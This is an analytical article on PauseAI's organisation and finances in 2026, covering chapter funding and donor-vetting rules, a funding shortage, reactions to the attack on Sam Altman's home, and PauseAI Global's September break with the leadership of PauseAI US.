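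Under the federated model, national chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own funds, and PauseAI Global provides only initial support for new ones. PauseAI Global could fund the British chapter, PauseAI UK, until the end of June 2026. When the chapter published its appeal, it had no money beyond that date. By a later update that month, it had raised about £5,000 from individuals, enough for roughly 18 days at its usual rate of spending.

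#### Anonymous gifts

Much of the money on offer came on the condition that the donor's name not be made public. Miller would have preferred to publish every donation, but accepted the condition because the chapter urgently needed to grow.

He saw good reasons for a donor to want privacy. An employee of an AI company might fear retaliation at work, and a donor to political candidates might not want the industry's campaign groups to target those candidates. But secrecy could also hide a donor who wanted to use PauseAI UK against a competitor, or who was betting that AI companies' shares would fall.

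Miller considered keeping donors' identities hidden from PauseAI UK as well, so that donors could not influence it. He rejected this because outsiders could not check that the staff did not know who the donors were, and because the organisation must avoid money from people under sanctions. He instead adopted a policy with two parts.

First, PauseAI UK must know who its donors are. Anyone giving more than £1,000 provides a name, an email address and a country of residence, and the chapter checks for sanctions, political office and public notoriety. For gifts above £10,000, it also asks about:

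- the donor's nationality and the account the payment will come from;
- where the money originally came from;
- whether the donor is acting for anyone else, including a foreign power;
- whether the donor will remain solvent after the gift;
- any major financial interest in AI, apart from broad holdings such as index funds.

The lower threshold is meant to catch people who split a large gift into smaller ones, but eleven gifts of £950 would total £10,450 without triggering either check.

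Second, the board decides whether to accept the money. It has four members: Miller, Meindertsma, the writer and futurist David Wood, and the AI alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock. Only Miller has ever received pay from PauseAI. If a donor has a financial stake that might favour a particular strategy, the board must ensure the gift is unrestricted, and PauseAI UK returns it if the donor tries to influence its work. Similar rules apply to people who advise other donors, since their recommendations can matter as much as the money.

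The policy lets three people besides the director object to a gift, but gives volunteers and the public no way to check their judgement. Because PauseAI UK engages in political activity, it is not a registered charity and does not have the extra disclosure duties that charities have. PauseAI Global, by contrast, had named nearly all its large donors on its website by December 2025. As fundraising moves from the centre to the chapters, supporters may learn less about who funds the movement.

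### PauseAI France has its own payroll

By mid-2026, PauseAI France had more than a hundred paying members and employed its own staff, and PauseAI Global called it the first self-sustaining chapter. It had launched ten local groups since December 2025.

Membership fees alone probably did not pay for this, unless they were unusually high or the chapter had far more than 100 members. A single salary of €45,000, the bottom of the range advertised for the French director, would require €450 a year from each of 100 members.

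Paying its own staff also changes the chapter's position in the federation. PauseAI uses the title Chapter Director for someone on PauseAI Global's payroll, and Chapter Lead for a volunteer or an employee of the chapter. If the French association pays its leader, that person answers to it as an employer, regardless of any reporting line to Tavera. PauseAI Global could not stop the salary, though it could still withdraw the chapter's use of the PauseAI name.

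## The funding shortage and the break with PauseAI US, mid-2026 to December 2026

In June 2026, six months after Fournes became CEO, PauseAI Global announced that it would run out of money in October. The announcement came in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the appeal in which da Rui and Fournes also explained the federation. They wrote that about 200 people were applying to volunteer every month, and that newcomers were arriving across the federation faster than PauseAI could take them in because it lacked money.

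They described three annual budgets:

| Budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two PauseCons a year, at their present size |
| About $1 million | An operations director, a policy director, a fundraising director and two regional organisers; larger PauseCons; seed money for new chapters, with a focus on Asia, and support for existing ones |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers instead of two; senior public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU; a content team; a chief of staff; the first paid campaigns; roughly ten times as much money for chapters |

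Even the smallest budget is at least half of what PauseAI had spent in its first three years. It would keep the organisation open but without a fundraiser, so the same shortage could easily return a year later. The middle budget includes a fundraising director so that PauseAI, which had depended heavily on the Future of Life Institute (FLI), would be "never again one grant away from closing".

One reader asked what PauseAI was telling its chapter organisers, who might want to know whether the central organisation would exist in six months. Fournes answered that he was being open with them but didn't want to alarm them unduly. He was confident of raising enough in time, and had just heard of a donation that should extend the funding by two months, to December. If the money ran out, PauseAI Global would "return to a volunteer-driven structure". That would undo much of the previous winter's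 reorganisation, because the federation relies on a paid organising director to supervise its chapters.

Fournes did not say how large the donation was. Two months on the survival budget would cost $50,000, but PauseAI Global was probably spending faster than that. If it still had the €200,000 or more that its published figures suggest, a four-month runway means it was spending at least €50,000 a month, and the donation was worth about €100,000.

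### What prospective donors thought

An advocate from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, argued for funding PauseAI and thought its closure would be a loss. PauseAI had influenced public debate in France on very little money, partly because Fournes publicly challenged Luc Julia, a prominent French sceptic about AI risk. CeSIA would have found that difficult because it works more closely with officials. The advocate also expected a mass movement on AI to appear anyway, and thought a group concerned with jobs or copyright might lead it if PauseAI did not.

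The same advocate was less sure that public pressure was the best way to influence governments. The recent American ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, had come about without any visible public campaign. Fournes replied that a decision one executive makes overnight can be reversed just as quickly by another, and that a large organised public makes a policy harder to undo. This is a reasonable argument for having a movement, but it doesn't show that PauseAI could build one in time.

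#### Reputation or reach

The CeSIA advocate then raised a possibly more serious problem. Surveys found that people agreed with slowing or pausing AI, yet few seemed to want to be associated with PauseAI. FLI's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and ControlAI, another campaigning organisation, had built a much larger audience.

Fournes thought this confused low reach with low reputation. FLI spent $17 million in 2024 alone, about 28 times what PauseAI had spent in three years, and ControlAI's budget was roughly ten times PauseAI's. He conceded that some well-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, deliberately kept their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. Signature counts can't separate the two explanations, since a poorly funded organisation and an unpopular one would both collect few. A donor would want to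 know which explanation was right, because extra funding can increase reach much more easily than it can repair a reputation.

#### The gap in the United States

Another reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because frontier AI is developed mainly in the US and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI Global operated in neither. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if started by American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for this figure. Australian volunteers answered that countries outside the race could propose a treaty without either superpower seeming to give in to the other.

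PauseAI Global could not easily fill the gap, because an organisation with its name was already there. In a short note near the top of the appeal, da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI US as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. Several readers thought this was inadequate.

Dave Kasten made the most detailed complaint. He had a personal stake, because Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had publicly criticised him. He argued that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without knowing how it and PauseAI US had developed together, and that an organisation asking for money should volunteer that history. He said he would not give PauseAI Global any money while it shared a name with PauseAI US and left out how closely the two had been linked at the start.

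Another commenter predicted that disclaimers would never work, because people would credit or blame each organisation, whatever its legal status, for what the other did. The commenter thought only a change of name would stop this.

The discussion supported that prediction. When one reader considered donating to PauseAI US instead, its development director, Alvaro Cuba, replied under PauseAI Global's appeal and offered to talk. The reader had a practical reason to prefer PauseAI US, because it is a 501(c)(3), the American tax status for charities, and most of the money the reader wanted to give was in a donor-advised fund, an account set aside for charitable gifts. The shared name could therefore send American donors to PauseAI US.

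Someone also asked why PauseAI US was separate. Da Rui deferred to Fournes, who was on leave and knew the history better, but Fournes did not answer in the discussion.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The shared name had already caused trouble after someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 10 April 2026. According to Fortune, the 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack, denied that the suspect had ever been a member and said that none of his messages contained an explicit call to violence.

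Elmore faced much of the questioning while on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She pointed out that the Discord server, which her organisation did not run, was global, public and separate from the channels PauseAI US used to organise. Five months later, PauseAI Global complained that her public statements reflected on it.

Outside experts disagreed about how much responsibility such groups bear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of the movement, told Fortune that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against equating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

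Elmore told Fortune that she had expelled the two future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. PauseAI US and PauseAI Global therefore agreed on lawful, nonviolent protest, and their later dispute was over how to talk about people.

It is unknown whether the attack cost either organisation any donations, but it made even an indirect association with violence more damaging for a group that was about to ask for money.

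### Did the Survival and Flourishing Fund refuse?

In the online discussion of the September break, one commenter partly blamed PauseAI Global's difficulties on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The commenter said SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling calls for violence, including jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. According to the commenter, SFF had more or less told PauseAI Global that it could not get funding for these reasons.

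The account is second-hand, and neither SFF nor PauseAI Global has confirmed it. Taken literally, its first part is too broad, because SFF did not object to advocacy as such. In 2026 it ran separate grant rounds on climate change and animal welfare, and it invited applications for "policy advocacy" in one and "legislative advocacy" in the other.

SFF's guidance for applicants to its main 2026 round, where PauseAI Global would have belonged, does not exclude public campaigns about AI, and charities from most countries could apply. SFF could still have refused to fund such campaigns without a published rule, because Jaan Tallinn, who finances the grants, gives SFF his own priorities and can change the final amounts.

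SFF money might have come too late anyway. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay the grants before the end of the year, but PauseAI Global expected to run out of money in October. A speculation grant would have been quicker. SFF had given PauseAI little before, so a refusal would have meant losing a possible source of money rather than an existing one. It is not established whether PauseAI Global applied in 2026, or whether SFF recommended any grants to it that autumn.

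### The September email

In early September 2026, Fournes told PauseAI's supporters by email that "PauseAI officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". He added that PauseAI looked forward to working with supporters in the US. The exact day of the email is uncertain, but one person replying in the discussion that followed wrote as though it were 4 September.

Fournes based the decision on a distinction between what people do and who they are. PauseAI would go on pointing out harmful actions but condemned "attacks on people's character". He gave several reasons:

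- Such attacks conflict with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence, both in principle and in their effects.
- A movement cannot win by vilifying people it wants to bring to the table.
- Personal drama and shaming cannot sustain a broad movement.
- The AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause, so PauseAI should make it easy for people with other views to come round.

The last reason reflects a difference in strategy. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an earlier fundraising post, Elmore had given up on persuading effective altruists, whose community supplies many of AI safety's donors and researchers. She expected that community to split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry. Fournes wanted to persuade people whom Elmore thought should be made to choose a side.

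#### Elmore's case

Elmore considered it wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them, and did not think there was a polite way to say so. According to a participant in the discussion, her published argument was that the situation is an emergency and that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore. By this account, she also argued that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public criticism of individuals brings in donations and volunteers. It is unclear which of these points, if any, she made in direct reply to the email.

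In a statement that Kasten had quoted under the June appeal, she also wrote that her posts "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". PauseAI Global therefore could not treat the posts as her personal views and distance itself from them while leaving its relationship with PauseAI US unchanged.

#### Support for the break

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, rejected the suggestion that the break was petty infighting. He believed PauseAI Global had legitimate reasons to cut ties. He wrote that in its position he would be "frantic" to do so and would probably change his own organisation's name. When a critic pressed him, he said he was not endorsing every reason in the email.

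Others described practical problems caused by the shared name. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI as a whole approved of Elmore's approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of what the American group did. These are only individual accounts, but they are direct evidence of the confusion that readers had warned about in June.

#### Objections to the rule

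Many people who accepted the break disliked the reason for it. One critic thought it absurd to treat an attack on someone's character as a kind of violence, since people have to judge each other's character to decide whom to trust. A campaign against AI companies especially needs such judgements because it may have to argue, for instance, that an executive who has broken past promises will probably break the next one.

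Another participant proposed a narrower rule that would avoid much of this difficulty. An organisation would state what someone had said and done, and let its members judge that person for themselves. PauseAI can check whether a company abandoned a commitment, but it can't know what thousands of volunteers think of the company's chief executive. This rule seems better than the one in the email because it is based on what an organisation can properly say on behalf of its members, and does not stretch the meaning of violence.

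Participants debated the meaning of violence again over Elmore's earlier call for Nuremberg-style trials of AI developers. Some read it as a call for state violence, partly because the Nuremberg trials had ended in executions and had applied law made after the fact. Others answered that asking for a trial means leaving the outcome to a court, which is how societies avoid private violence. If a funder did use a broad definition of calls for violence, a group's funding could depend on an argument like this.

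Another objection was that a confrontational wing helps a movement by making its moderates look more reasonable. One participant said that scholars of social movements roughly agree on this, but had a low opinion of the field's standards. Even if it is true, the effect probably works better when the public can tell the two wings apart, which is hard when both are called PauseAI.

#### Was it about money?

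The commenter who reported SFF's refusal suspected that PauseAI Global's real motive was fear of upsetting large funders and their political allies. The timing is consistent with this, because PauseAI Global was short of money and at least one prospective donor had told it in June that the shared name was an obstacle.

But breaking with PauseAI US would not have solved the problem this commenter described, because if SFF had barred all advocacy, PauseAI Global would still have been ineligible. PauseAI Global's largest funder, FLI, had also given money to PauseAI US. The break is easier to explain as a response to pressure from donors, potential allies and people put off joining than as a bid for one grant.

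### Why PauseAI Global could only disendorse

PauseAI Global had much less leverage over PauseAI US than over ordinary chapters, because the American organisation was legally separate and funded itself. The Dutch board could not dismiss Elmore or choose her successor.

Before the break, PauseAI listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters and gave PauseAI US as an example of the national organisations it coordinated. PauseAI's *National Groups* described "coaching and monitoring" to keep such groups in line with the global strategy. The leader of PauseAI's volunteer software team had once written that PauseAI and PauseAI US worked closely together and shared many members. A visitor to the website could reasonably have concluded that PauseAI Global supervised PauseAI US and approved of its work.

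PauseAI Global could change that impression by itself, so disendorsement made sense as a remedy. Fournes's wording applied only to the "current" leadership, so the two organisations could reconcile if PauseAI US changed its leaders. It is not clear whether the Dutch board voted on the decision. A break with PauseAI US could count as an external relationship matter, which Fournes could decide alone, or as a major structural change, which needed the board's approval.

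#### Who owns the name?

It is unclear who owns the PauseAI name in the US, or whether PauseAI US ever signed a licence to use it. The Federation Charter can't settle this by itself, because it would bind PauseAI US only if PauseAI US had agreed to it. PauseAI Global issued version 1.0 of the charter more than two years after PauseAI US was incorporated.

If there was a licence, PauseAI Global could presumably have revoked it, so it would have had some other reason for taking a milder step, such as the cost of a lawsuit between two small charities. If there was no licence, PauseAI Global would have to show that it had a better right to the name. That could be difficult, because American trade mark law gives weight to who has used a name in the country, and PauseAI US had used it there since early 2024.

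One of two solutions suggested by participants in the discussion was for PauseAI Global to rename itself, as Yudkowsky would probably have done. One person worried that this would reward PauseAI US by leaving it with the brand, but acknowledged that an organisation can only change what it controls. Renaming would also require rebranding chapters in more than fifteen countries.

The other idea was for a funder to broker a deal in which the international organisation would get the American name and Elmore would found a new group with a more combative name. A funder might succeed where the Dutch foundation could not, because PauseAI US also needed donations. One commenter thought PauseAI US might not survive if the dispute put off its donors.

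### The position in December 2026

Later in September, Fournes urged people in AI safety to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians, because public interest had surged and the chance might not come again. In June he and da Rui had argued that a movement needs staff and structures in place before such a moment arrives. He now believed it had arrived, but wrote that PauseAI was "capacity constrained". He also suggested demands for American campaigners to make, including a treaty between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, although PauseAI Global no longer endorsed the leaders of PauseAI US, the only organisation there with its name.

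PauseAI's French chapter was still campaigning under the PauseAI name in November. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported that Pause IA had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty. This is little evidence about the Dutch foundation's finances, because the French chapter was self-sustaining and could have continued without the foundation.

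According to the dates Fournes gave, PauseAI Global would run out of money around December 2026 unless it raised more. It is not clear whether it raised more money, cut staff, returned to relying on volunteers, changed its name or started a new group in the US.
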